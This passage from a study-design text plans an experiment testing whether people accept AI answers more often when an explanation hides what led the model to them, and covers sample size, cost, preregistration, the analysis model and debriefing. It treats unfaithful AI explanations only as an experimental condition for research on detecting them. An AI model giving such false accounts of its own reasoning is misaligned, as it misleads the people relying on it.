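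A reasonable plan is therefore 160 people in each of the three groups, or 480 in total, plus extras to replace those who fail the checks. If the session takes 40 minutes and the researchers pay $24.40 an hour, as *Explanation Navigator* did, the 480 participants will cost about $7,800 before bonuses and platform fees. A sample of this size is feasible, since *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 7,455 judgments from 693 people.

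### Preregistration and debriefing

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish the questions, the texts, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. They should name one main comparison, which here is F with the omitting text against F with the admitting text, and label everything else as secondary or exploratory. The analysis could use a model of this form:

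log-odds of accepting = group + (answer right or wrong) + (group × right or wrong) + trial number + participant + question + (question × group)

The third term tests whether explanations affect right and wrong answers differently. The last three account for differences between people, between questions, and in how well the explanation works on each question. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* included a similar interaction because some explanations in its pilot study seemed to favour one of the two possible answers.

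The design involves deceiving one group, since the omitting text gives a false account of what led the model to its answer. Asking participants to consent to this in advance would defeat the purpose, but the researchers can still avoid lying about the study itself. *Can Humans Detect AI?* told volunteers it was about how people use AI writing tools, which was true but broader than the hypothesis. The invitation to this study could say it is about how people use answers from AI.

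Researchers should debrief participants after asking them to guess the study's purpose. The debriefing should identify the wrong answers and correct them, because some participants will have finished the task believing false statements. It should also tell those who read the omitting text that the explanations misstated what led the model to its answers, and let them withdraw their data. Asking them again what produced one of the answers would show whether the correction worked.
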